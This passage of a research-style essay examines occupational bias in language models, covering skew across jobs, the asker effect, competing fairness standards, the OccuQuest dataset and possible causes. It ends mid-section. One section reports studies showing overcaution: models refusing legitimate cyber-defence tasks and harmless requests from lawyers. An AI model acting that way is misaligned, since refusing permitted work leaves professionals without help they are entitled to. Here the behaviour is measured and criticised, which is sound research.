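# Occupational bias in large language models: how answer quality varies across jobs and how to measure it

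## What does it mean for a language model to serve some occupations better than others?

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People in many occupations now use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions that come up at work. The answers are better for some occupations than for others. Occupational bias is a gap in answer quality between occupations that leaves some workers worse served and that harder questions, stricter grading and chance do not explain.

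In *OccuQuest*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) expected language models to do well on questions about building chatbots but to struggle with a welder's question about lack of fusion, which means that the weld metal has not bonded with the plate beneath it. They expected this because few welders contribute to the data for instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a pretrained model on example requests and responses so that it follows instructions.

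A model can serve an occupation worse in several ways. A wrong answer might have the welder turn the current down when the joint needs more heat. A vague one might recommend checking settings and technique, which applies to any bad weld. An unsafe one might suggest cleaning the plate with a chlorinated solvent, whose vapour can turn into toxic phosgene near the arc. The programmer faces less physical danger, but a fix that corrects the total and opens the database to attackers is also unsafe. The model may also refuse to answer, or pitch the answer at the wrong level, for example by explaining what welding is to someone who has done it for twenty years.

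These failures have no natural common scale. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, point out that refusing to answer a direct question is probably bad service from a customer service chatbot but good service from a tutoring chatbot instructed not to give answers away. Auditors therefore have to define quality for each use. If they rank occupations by a single score, they also decide, knowingly or not, how many vague answers are as bad as one dangerous answer.

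### Skew between occupations

Occupational skew is any difference in a model's measured answer quality between occupations, whatever its cause. To write it down, let $s(m,q)$ be the score of model $m$ on question $q$, and let $D_o$ be the distribution of questions that come up in occupation $o$. The model's mean score for that occupation is

$$S_o(m) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D_o}[\,s(m,q)\,]$$

and the skew is the spread of $S_o(m)$ across occupations. The simplest measure of spread is the distance between the best-served and the worst-served occupation, $\max_o S_o(m) - \min_o S_o(m)$. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for assessing how fairly models treat different groups, describes this difference and also the ratio of the lowest value to the highest. With scores of 0.8 for programmers and 0.6 for welders, the difference is 0.2 and the ratio 0.75.

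The result depends on what goes into the formula, starting with the list of occupations. American studies mostly draw on two government schemes. One is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use to classify workers. It has 867 detailed occupations, grouped into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. The major groups cover a wide range of jobs. Welders, for example, belong to Production, and programmers to Computer and Mathematical. An average over all of Production can therefore look respectable even if the model serves welders poorly.

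The companion scheme is O*NET, a free database of occupations and their tasks. The U.S. Department of Labor sponsors it and updates it through surveys of workers, with occupation experts filling in for some jobs. O*NET follows the SOC, holds data on 923 occupations and links more than 19,000 task statements to work activities. It appeals to test builders because it gives them a ready description of what a welder, for example, does at work.

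Not every study uses these lists. Xue and colleagues took 26 categories from the recruitment site Workable, so their "Facilities" category has no exact SOC counterpart, and comparing results between studies requires some matching up of categories. The official categories also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024) concerns a revision planned for 2028.

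The question distribution $D_o$ is harder to determine, because nobody has a full record of what welders ask. Test builders instead use sources that are available, such as official guidance, questions from public forums or questions that another model generates. Each source covers a different part of the job, so switching sources can change $S_o(m)$ considerably even when the model stays the same.

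An item is one test question together with its scoring key. In a closed-book test, the model answers items without web search or documents, so the test measures what the model has retained from training but not what a worker gets from a chatbot with search switched on. For longer answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two answers to the same question, then compare them again in reversed order, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. This guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first, but the judgments can still be less reliable for welding than for code if the judge knows less about welding.

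*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) reports a large skew between occupations. In its closed-book test, leading models scored around 78 to 80% on questions for healthcare practitioners and 36 to 43% on questions for office and administrative support. It is unclear whether this skew is bias, because the healthcare questions may have been easier.

### The asker effect

Skew compares different questions. A separate effect can appear when the question stays the same and only the person asking seems to change. The asker effect is a change in the answer to one fixed question when only the user's stated job or background changes. If $s(m,q,j)$ is the score of the answer when the user claims job $j$, the effect of claiming job $j$ instead of job $k$ is

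$$A_q(j,k) = s(m,q,j) - s(m,q,k)$$

Researchers test for occupational bias with matched pairs: they send a model the same question twice, changing one detail about the user. For example, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) adds a sentence stating the user's profession to the end of otherwise identical questions. A model's answers also vary between runs, so each side of the comparison should be an average over several runs.

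The two effects can occur separately. A model that is weak on welding will answer the lack-of-fusion question badly whether the user is a welder or a programmer, which is skew without an asker effect. Another model might score equally well on both trades' questions but give a less detailed answer whenever the user mentions being a welder. A test can also mix the two effects by accident. If every welding question opens with a statement that the user is a welder, and every programming question with a statement that the user is a programmer, then $S_o(m)$ contains both effects, and they cannot be separated using those scores alone.

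An asker effect is not always a fault, since an apprentice in the second week of training may be better off with a simpler answer than an inspector would want. How to interpret the effect depends largely on what $s$ measures. Fuentes and Mueller scored answers by reading level, using the average of two standard readability formulas. A difference on that measure shows that the text became harder or easier to read, but not that it became worse.

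### When does skew count as bias?

Researchers have disagreed for years about what "bias" means. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complain that people use the word sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation. They prefer an older, neutral sense in which "bias simply refers to deviation from a standard", which may be statistical, moral or legal. Other definitions include unfairness. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) adopts Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, under which biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Fairlearn defines unfairness by the harm done to people, whatever the cause, and so avoids the word "bias" when describing what its software does.

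In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. They reasonably ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For occupations, reserving "skew" for the measurement and "bias" for the judgement partly meets this demand. But judging a skew to be bias still requires a standard, and there are at least three to choose from.

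The most obvious standard is equal scores, under which any gap between $S_o(m)$ for welders and for programmers counts as bias. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) calls equality of error rates one of the most intuitive notions of fairness but shows a problem with it as a target. If all groups are forced to have the same error, that shared error is never lower than any group's error in a solution that makes the worst-off group's error as small as possible. Equality can therefore make results less accurate for some groups without improving them for any other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) cites work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering average recall, the share of true cases that a system finds, for every group. A chatbot developer could likewise meet the equal-scores standard by making answers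 worse for programmers, without improving them for welders.

Requiring equal scores also fails to account for the possibility that some questions are harder for anyone to answer. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides a model's error into a part due to an insufficiently flexible model, a part due to the particular training sample, and noise, which would remain whatever the learning method. If noise differs between two groups, no model can equalise their errors without extra information or a deliberate loss of accuracy. Welding questions may well be noisier than others. If a welder describes a bad joint in two lines and leaves out the process and the plate thickness, no expert could answer with confidence. The remedy is to ask for those details, since better training cannot supply them.

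A second standard, equal shortfall, tries to deal with this by comparing the model with a competent practitioner who answers the same questions under the same grading. If $H_o$ is the practitioner's mean score, the shortfall is $H_o - S_o(m)$, and bias means that some occupations have a larger shortfall than others. *Fair for All* (Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) develops a related idea for classifiers. It compares accuracy on each group with the best that any available classifier could achieve on that group, so that a group that is inherently hard to classify does not hold the others back. Equal shortfall replaces that best classifier with a practitioner, which means paying competent people, such as welders, to take the test. It also raises a moral concern, because a weak model will look fair on questions that practitioners often get wrong, and those may be the questions on which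 workers most need help.

The remaining standard is equal usefulness, which is measured by how much better off the worker is with the answer than without it. This depends on facts outside the answer, such as how long it takes to check, what else the worker could consult and how much harm a mistake would do. A programmer can run the corrected function within a minute, but a welder may learn that the advice was bad only when an inspector cuts the joint open.

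The table uses invented numbers to show how the standards can disagree.

| Occupation | Model's score | Practitioner's score | Shortfall | Minutes saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80 | 98 | 18 | 12 |
| Welders | 60 | 65 | 5 | 9 |
| Pharmacists | 75 | 85 | 10 | 1 |

The occupation that the same model serves worst on the same day depends on the measure. Its answers to welders get the lowest raw scores. Its shortfall is largest for programmers, where it scores 18 points below a good colleague. Its answers are least useful to pharmacists, who in this example must look up every dose in an official reference anyway and so gain almost nothing from a fairly accurate answer.

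Usefulness is the standard closest to what "worse served" means, but it is the hardest to measure. Shortfall is a workable substitute where researchers have practitioners' scores. Raw scores can show where to look for occupational bias, but they cannot establish it alone because they do not account for difficulty. None of these standards has to aim at strict equality. Fairlearn describes bounded group loss, which requires only that the average loss for each group stay below a fixed limit. For a chatbot, that would mean a minimum average quality for every occupation, even if programmers got better answers than others.

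### Other uses of the name

A search for "occupational bias" turns up a good deal of work on other subjects, much of it on stereotypes about who does which job. In *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024) had models name occupations for people of a stated gender, ethnicity and religion, and compared the results with US labour statistics. Fuentes and Mueller use the phrase for the influence of a user's gender, race or income on a model's internal representation of that user's competence.

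*A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of 580 occupations with those of survey respondents in the United Kingdom. Such ratings don't measure how well a model serves an occupation, since a model could rate welding very highly and still give welders poor advice.

### What kind of harm is it?

Xue and colleagues call the effect an allocative harm, citing a 2017 work by Solon Barocas and co-authors. Blodgett and colleagues, who include Barocas, explain that this kind of harm arises when an automated system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly between social groups. A model that gives a poor answer about a weld is not distributing either, so the effect better fits what the fairness literature calls a quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for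 one person than for another. Fairlearn applies this term even where nobody gains or loses an opportunity, and gives uneven accuracy in document search as an example.

The older label, allocation harm, has some merit because a vague answer does leave the welder without information. Fairlearn counts withholding information as an allocation harm, and so do Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) in *Sociotechnical Harms*, which classifies harms drawn from 172 articles and frameworks. But Shelby and colleagues mostly have in mind decisions about who gets housing, benefits or work, and if every bad answer counted as withheld information, the quality-of-service category would cover little. In Microsoft's *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*, Hanna Wallach, a co-author of the 2017 work, and Miroslav Dudík present allocation and quality-of-service harms as separate types.

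Shelby and colleagues divide quality-of-service harms into alienation, increased labour and loss of service or benefit. A welder who rewrites a question three times to get a usable answer is doing increased labour. Harvey and colleagues have already applied the concept of quality-of-service harms to chatbots. They asked Amazon's assistant Rufus shopping questions in several English dialects and found that it gave lower-quality responses to the minoritised ones. When they asked in African American English whether a jacket was machine washable, Rufus returned links to other jackets.

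Shelby and colleagues tie the category to social identity, such as disability, ethnicity, gender or race, and an occupation is not obviously an identity of that kind. Fairlearn's looser version allows any grouping that a designer has reason to watch, including whether someone is a native speaker of a language, so occupation fits easily. Labels also vary between authors. Blodgett and colleagues and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) both classify differences in system performance as representational harms, the family that includes stereotyping and demeaning language. This seems a poor fit for occupations, because an answer about a weld can be useless without expressing any view of welders.

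The choice of label matters because it determines what evidence a researcher needs. Comparing answers is enough to show a quality-of-service harm, but showing an allocative harm requires evidence about who received which opportunities or resources. Blodgett and colleagues found that 21% of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four papers proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. *OccuQuest* has the same mismatch, since its evaluations compare and rate answers but do not track jobs or pay. Poor service could still lead to an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues give the example of job application videos, where a system that performs worse for some applicants may affect who gets hired. Something similar could happen if employers began to judge staff by what they produce with an AI assistant, but showing it would take data on pay and promotion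 as well as test scores.

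## Why might some occupations get worse answers, and does more balanced training help?

Xue and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba gave occupational bias its name in October 2023 and attributed it to training data. They thought people close to the AI industry supply more of that data than welders do, so they built OccuQuest, a dataset with examples spread more evenly across jobs. Their explanation is plausible, but the models they compared also differed in other ways, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of balance. There are also rival explanations: workers in some occupations hardly use chatbots, some work leaves little data for a model to learn from, and models refuse some legitimate professional questions.

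### The job mix of training data

Xue and colleagues examined three datasets that developers were then using for instruction tuning. More than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly by hand. ShareGPT consists of conversations between users and ChatGPT. WizardLM consists of simple instructions that ChatGPT expanded into more complex ones. The team drew 10,000 random samples from each dataset and asked ChatGPT which of Workable's 26 job categories each sample belonged to. The table shows the percentage of samples in some of these categories, with OccuQuest for comparison.

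| Category | Dolly | ShareGPT | WizardLM | OccuQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and Development | 5.4 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| Engineering | 4.9 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Healthcare | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Construction | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Facilities | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Real estate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Others (no particular job) | 45.9 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 5.0 |

IT and Development has about 60 times the share of Facilities in WizardLM, but three times the share in OccuQuest. Dolly does not fit the OccuQuest paper's explanation well, because employees of a technology company wrote all of it, yet it is the least lopsided of the three older datasets. Almost half of what they wrote had nothing to do with any particular job, and IT and Development made up only about a tenth of the rest, compared with more than a fifth in ShareGPT and WizardLM.

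The count is also rough because ChatGPT was prompted to choose five categories for every question. The prompt's worked example put a question about cost-estimating software under Accounting, IT and Development, Engineering, Construction, and Production. The percentages are therefore probably shares of labels, not of questions, and ChatGPT may have added the IT and Development label whenever a question involved software, regardless of the asker's occupation.

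Even if only a small share of the tuning examples are about welding, the model may still have learned a lot about it in pretraining, which uses far more text, presumably including some about welding. Tuning can change how the model uses that knowledge. Fuentes and Mueller compared models before and after instruction tuning, using a score for how much expertise the model attributes to the user. The scores for different occupations shifted considerably, while the ordering of demographic groups stayed much the same. So tuning does affect how models treat occupations, but we can't tell from a shift in this score whether anyone got worse answers.

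### How Xue and colleagues built OccuQuest

Xue and colleagues obtained nearly all of OccuQuest by questioning ChatGPT, in a version based on GPT-3.5. The work had five steps:

1. They collected 1,037 job titles from Workable, each with about seven one-sentence responsibilities.
2. For each responsibility, they told ChatGPT that it was very experienced in the job and asked for the ten topics that would concern it most. One topic for accountants was access control policies, meaning rules about who may open financial records.
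3. They asked for ten questions on each topic. Direct requests had produced questions that were much alike, so they had ChatGPT list different keywords first and write a question around each.
4. ChatGPT answered the questions, in some cases after an instruction to answer as a member of the occupation.
5. ChatGPT wrote dialogues in which a newcomer brings a problem at work to a veteran.

The team removed near-duplicates, replies under 50 words, and replies in which ChatGPT apologised for being an AI assistant. This left 117,090 question-and-answer pairs and 31,682 dialogues, covering 1,013 occupations and 31,811 topics. The dataset cost about $300 in fees.

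The price is low because no practitioner wrote any of the data. The OccuQuest paper acknowledges that the data may contain ChatGPT's factual errors and that there was no effective way to review it all. Training on OccuQuest can pass ChatGPT's knowledge of welding to a weaker model, but it can't add to that knowledge.

The dataset is also balanced only by job category. Most categories get similar shares of the data, but they contain very different numbers of jobs. Healthcare covers 119 occupations with about 92 queries each, and Construction covers 30 with about 224 each. Workable's groupings can also be odd, with air traffic controllers under Facilities and coroners under Hospitality. Balancing by occupation or by number of workers would produce a different dataset, and the authors do not justify balancing by category.

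### What the tests found

Xue and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on OccuQuest and called the result OccuLLaMA. They tested it on three sets of 250 questions. The first had ten held-out OccuQuest questions from each of 25 categories. The second came from the Real estate category, which they had left out of training entirely to see whether the model would also improve on jobs it had not been trained on. The third had real questions from the website Quora, again ten per category.

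GPT-4 judged OccuLLaMA's answers against those of other LLaMA models. Across the three sets, OccuLLaMA won more than 80% of its comparisons with both Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT, and the model trained on the WizardLM data. Against the WizardLM-trained model, it won 86.4% on the Quora questions. Against Tulu, which was trained on a mixture of datasets, it won more than 60% and lost fewer than 20%. ChatGPT remained clearly ahead of OccuLLaMA.

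Three people also rated answers to 100 of the questions on a scale from 1 to 5. OccuLLaMA scored 4.45 for helpfulness, close to ChatGPT's 4.57 and above WizardLM (4.19), Tulu (4.05) and Vicuna (3.79). Scores for honesty, which in this study included whether the information was correct, hardly differed: 4.77 for OccuLLaMA, 4.75 for Tulu and 4.73 for WizardLM. As far as these raters could tell, OccuLLaMA was more helpful than Tulu and WizardLM but not noticeably more accurate. However, all three raters came from the authors' own labs and had published on neural networks, so they may have missed mistakes about subjects such as weld penetration.

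Xue and colleagues also made ProLLaMA by training LLaMA on OccuQuest and the Tulu mixture together. The 7B version solved 31.2% of the grade-school maths problems in a test called GSM8K, the best result among the models of its size that they compared. The models are now of historical interest only, but it still matters whether the results support the claim that training on a more balanced mix of jobs gives neglected occupations better answers.

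### Did balance make the difference?

The closest evidence is the pattern across categories. OccuLLaMA's lead over Vicuna was smaller in Engineering and in IT and Development, where Vicuna's training data was already rich. The paper reports similar patterns with Tulu and WizardLM, and describes Construction and Production, where the older datasets had little useful data, as particular strengths of OccuLLaMA. We would expect this if the job mix mattered. But each category had only ten questions, so one answer moves a category's win rate by ten percentage points. If OccuLLaMA's true win rate were 80% everywhere, chance alone would still produce category results from 60% to 100%.

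To isolate the effect of balanced training, Xue and colleagues would have needed a second model trained on equally many ChatGPT answers of similar length, but with a lopsided job mix. They did not train one, and the models they did compare are poor substitutes. The WizardLM dataset has 143,000 items, close to the 145,772 in OccuQuest's training set, but its answers are more than a quarter shorter on average and were produced partly by an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 was told to ignore length when judging, but it may still have favoured the longer answers.

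Vicuna looks like a better match, since it also learned from ChatGPT's answers, in similar numbers and of similar length. But it sometimes drifted into unrelated text. When the researchers asked it about lack of fusion, it advised inspecting the weld and then switched, in the middle of a word, to an account of the 1992 US presidential campaign. When they asked about historical fashion, it produced the table of contents of a market report on men's clothing. More welding examples would probably not fix this fault, yet every such answer presumably counted as a win for OccuLLaMA.

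Another problem is that two of the three test sets came from the same generator as the training data, so OccuLLaMA had already been trained on tens of thousands of questions in the same style. It also won by wide margins on real estate questions, despite having no real estate examples in its training data. The authors present this as evidence that the benefit generalises, but it may count against their explanation. Some knowledge could have carried over from sales, law or finance, but a simpler explanation is that OccuLLaMA had learned a good general way of answering questions about work. In that case, the even spread across jobs may have mattered little. The Quora questions are stronger evidence because people wrote them, but they don't separate the effect of balance from that of the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

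Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show that occupational skew had shrunk. Skew concerns one model's scores across occupations, whereas a win rate compares two models within one occupation:

$$W_o(m_1, m_2) = \Pr_{q \sim D_o}[\,s(m_1,q) > s(m_2,q)\,]$$

A new model that gives slightly better answers to almost every question can win 85% of comparisons in every category and still answer programmers better than welders by the same margin as before. Xue and colleagues did not report a score for each occupation, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap narrowed.

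ProLLaMA comes a little closer to a controlled experiment because it was trained on Tulu's data plus OccuQuest, so it can be compared with Tulu. The 7B version scored 46.2 against Tulu's 44.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and 31.2 against 26.8 on the maths problems, but 35.5 against 37.0 on a set of reasoning tasks. The OccuQuest paper suggests that the maths gain came from fields such as accounting and from the step-by-step way many jobs solve problems. It could equally have come from adding 145,000 ChatGPT examples of any kind. The advantage nearly vanished with the 13B models, which tied at 49.2 on MMLU and differed by less than a point in maths.

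### Who uses chatbots at work

The imbalance in training data may itself come from who uses chatbots. ShareGPT's mix of occupations reflects what people were asking ChatGPT about. If developers train on users' conversations or ratings, occupations whose workers seldom use chatbots will have little influence on how the models develop.

Use is uneven across occupations. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) analysed exposure scores from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Of 756 occupations, at least half scored zero and only 67 scored above 0.30. The mean was 0.077. Computer programmers scored highest (0.745), followed by customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists and market research analysts. Scores tended to be higher in occupations where programming is important (a correlation of 0.455) and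 lower where the work involves operating and controlling equipment (−0.456).

Low use may not cause poor answers. Welders might instead give up on chatbots because the answers are bad, or the two might be unrelated, with welders rarely using chatbots because their work occupies both hands. As a rough check, we can use Jadhav and Danve's test of four models on 263 text tasks covering O\*NET's 35 skills. If use improved models, we might expect them to do better on the skills that matter most in heavily exposed jobs. The models did slightly worse on those skills, though the correlation of −0.196 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because the scoring method rewarded long answers so much that the models scored higher on hard tasks than on easy ones.

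Questions about a field also don't always come from people who work in it. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied 583,043 prompts that contributors to the data company Scale AI sent to its chat application between October 2024 and September 2025, and took each user's job from their résumé. Technology professionals sent 30.4% of the technology questions, but health professionals sent only 11.0% of the health questions and legal professionals 3.7% of the legal questions. Training data drawn from these prompts would include many questions from technology professionals but few from legal professionals, even if it covered law well as a topic.

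This matters because practitioners ask different questions from other users. In the same data, healthcare professionals asked more about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, while other users asked more about exercise, sleep and fatigue. Practitioners' questions are also harder. Gu and colleagues classified 61.2% of the questions medical professionals asked in their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7% of those legal professionals asked in theirs. Training examples from the general public may therefore do little to prepare a model for the questions these professionals ask.

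User ratings could have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues analysed 108,176 side-by-side comparisons and found that a user's profession affected which model they preferred, even after accounting for topic. On coding tasks, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. A model tuned to the average vote may therefore suit some professions better than others. However, these figures only describe who asks, what they ask and which answers they like. Whether two professions prefer the same model or different ones doesn't show whether either gets good advice.

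### Work that leaves little to learn from

Some knowledge may also never reach a model because people rarely write it down. An experienced welder may recognise a good weld pool by its look and sound without ever having described it. The evidence that this causes poor answers is indirect. It comes from studies of which tasks suit training, not from tests of what models know about unwritten skills.

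*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) looks at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score for each attempt. The researchers attribute much of the recent progress in AI to this method, which needs tasks that a developer can reproduce in software. They had a language model assess 17,951 O\*NET tasks. Tasks that require a body got zero. The model rated the rest on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result, how easily software can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. The average of these ratings gave each task an index score from 0 to 100.

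Some 43.9% of the tasks failed the physical test, and 47 occupations, including stonemasons and dishwashers, scored zero overall. Computer and Mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, while Installation and Maintenance averaged 11.7 and Construction 7.6. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated this with two other models, the new occupation scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.97.

The index concerns whether a model can learn to do a job, not whether it can answer questions about it. A chatbot can explain why mortar cracks even though it can't lay stone. The two abilities might be indirectly linked, because a model that has fixed thousands of programs has probably learned something about debugging that it can explain, and it has no comparable practice with masonry. But the index is a poor guide to which questions models get right. Office and Administrative Support ranks second,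 at 53.2, yet leading models did badly on that group's questions in the closed-book test by Krishnan and colleagues.

The records that companies do collect come largely from desk work. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports that Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. They also describe start-ups that build simulated workplaces with an email inbox and a Slack account. Dolly similarly relied on the staff of a technology company. Recordings like these can teach a model much about how office staff use software, but they contain almost nothing about how plumbers do their work.

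### Refusals of legitimate questions

Safety training can also make a model refuse questions that are part of someone's job. Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), using 2,390 prompts from a US collegiate competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models' refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software, but was zero for reading logs.

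Refusals depended heavily on wording. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Defenders can hardly avoid these words because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. Explaining that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests with such an explanation, compared with 11.6% of those without. Some of that difference could be because students gave explanations when a request was already sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the explanations were probably part of the cause.

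The figures need careful reading because the researchers used pattern matching to detect refusals, and they counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as flat denials. Newer models may also behave differently. Even so, the finding complicates the training-data explanation, because cyber defenders work in computing, the field with the richest data, and the models still failed to help with some of their most urgent tasks.

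Criminal lawyers face a similar problem. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, tested four small open models that a lawyer could run on a local computer to keep case files confidential. They used harmless requests that sound alarming, 200 on each of five subjects such as violence and illegal acts. They sent each request with and without an introduction in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. The introductions increased refusals in three of the four models, an unwelcome asker effect. Apertus, for example, refused 4 of the 200 English requests on sexual subjects when the user gave no job and 34 when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused almost nothing with or without an introduction.

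A smaller check on 30 real legal documents found an effect in the same direction for one model. Llama 3.1 refused to work on 3 of the English versions when the user gave no introduction and on 16 when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that 30 documents are too few for firm statistics, but the results make it less likely that the effect is due to the use of artificial test questions.

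Refusals appear to be much rarer in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) reports explicit refusals of open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures are hard to compare directly with those of Campbell and colleagues, because *HealMed* uses a stricter definition that counts only replies that decline and offer nothing of substance. Still, the difference between 10.2% and 0.44% for GPT-4o is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. Refusals therefore seem to cause poor service in a few occupations whose everyday vocabulary overlaps with that of crime or attack, but they are unlikely to explain a poor answer about a weld.

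### Balanced training since OccuQuest

Researchers have since trained models across many occupations on a larger scale, mostly to build agents that read files, use software and produce documents such as reports and spreadsheets. Many measure progress on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. They usually report results as Elo ratings, which combine wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a single number. Ratings from different studies aren't directly comparable.

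Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, observe that when a model invents work tasks freely, they tend to collapse towards common occupations and generic assignments. To prevent this, they start from O\*NET and choose candidate tasks one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

$$\Delta = \sum_{d} \frac{1}{1 + n_d}$$

The index $d$ covers four features of a task, namely its occupation, type of activity, way of working and kind of input file, and $n_d$ is the number of tasks already chosen that match the candidate on that feature. The first task from an occupation therefore scores 1 for that feature, the second 1/2 and the tenth 1/10, so the selection favours occupations with few tasks so far. Training on 2,169 worked examples raised one model's GDPval rating from 1380 to 1446.

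However, the method can only balance the tasks it starts with. Su and colleagues first removed every O\*NET task that a worker cannot do digitally, which left 246 occupations. This filter would remove welding, for example, though it might keep a welder's paperwork.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, also spread their tasks evenly, with 20,000 across 65 O\*NET occupations. They build each task around real public files, arguing that work produces plenty of records but people rarely organise them into something an agent can learn from. Using real files also addresses a weakness of OccuQuest, whose questions and answers all came from ChatGPT. The GDPval rating of Zhu and colleagues' model rose from 1053 to 1352, and its score on JobBench, which tests work that people would like to hand over to AI, rose from 15.0 to 25.2. But they did not train a comparison model on 20,000 unevenly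 distributed tasks, a control that was also missing in 2023. They also give no scores by occupation, so we can't tell whether the worst-served occupations gained the most.

The largest of these efforts, *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does include controlled comparisons, though of other factors. It covers 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. Two models completed the same tasks, and a smaller model was trained on the results of each. The smaller model rated 235 Elo points higher when it learned from the stronger model, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. Better planning and the repair of faulty tasks together added 81 points. Better demonstrations can therefore make a large difference even when job coverage stays the same. This strengthens the suspicion that OccuLLaMA owed much of its success to ChatGPT's answers.

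*Agent Data Protocol* (2025) comes closest to directly testing a varied training mix, though it varies the kind of computer task rather than the occupation. It compares training on a broad mixture with training on data for one kind of task, using the same agent setup and evaluation. On a benchmark of real software problems, the model Qwen-3-8B scored 16.6% after training on the mixture and 11.0% after training on software data alone. The mixture did better even on software tasks, though some of the gain could come from having more data rather than more variety. If occupations work the same way, adding examples for welders need not make answers worse for programmers.

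Other researchers have tried to get more realistic material from the generating model. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) notes that simple requests for synthetic questions tend to return little more than a rephrased task description. The paper instead has a model play a particular worker, with an employer, a job title and years of experience, and asks this worker for a prompt that saved time on an O\*NET task. A stronger model then checks that someone in the occupation would really do this. This is more elaborate than telling ChatGPT that it is an experienced accountant, but the prompts still depend on a model's idea of the worker.

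Developers of general models now use similar data. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on thousands of synthetic work environments from various professional fields. These environments must run locally and reset easily, which again favours work done on a computer. Not all new datasets aim for an even spread. WorkForge, the dataset in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), has 16,665 tasks in 40 domains, and the four largest domains contain 31.9% of the tasks, compared with 10% if tasks were divided equally.

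A fairly simple experiment would settle whether balanced training helps. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same number of answers from the same teacher model, one with ShareGPT's mix of occupations and the other with an even mix. Welders and other practitioners would then write questions for each occupation and grade the answers. The grades would show whether the even mix narrows the gap between occupations or raises all the scores together. Most of the budget would have to go to the practitioners, because the training need not cost much. OccuQuest's data cost about $300, and OccuLLaMA took less than eight hours to train on one server.

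## What makes a question specific to a practitioner, and where do such questions come from?

A test can show that a model serves welders badly only if its questions require knowledge of welding. Many questions in occupational datasets don't require knowledge of the occupation they are meant for. For example, OccuQuest has a question for auto mechanics about handling customer concerns, which a hotel receptionist could answer just as well without knowing anything about cars.

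A practitioner-specific question is one that arises in doing a job and that competent members of the occupation answer much better than outsiders. If $p_{\text{in}}(q)$ is the practitioners' mean score on question $q$ and $p_{\text{out}}(q)$ is the mean score of educated people from other fields under the same grading, the gap is

$$G(q) = p_{\text{in}}(q) - p_{\text{out}}(q)$$

A practitioner-specific question should show a large gap between practitioners and outsiders, and its answer should also depend on the occupation's own methods, rules or materials. The second condition is needed because lawyers might beat outsiders on any question that involves reading a long, dull document, simply because they have had more practice.

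A welder might ask a chatbot any of these questions:

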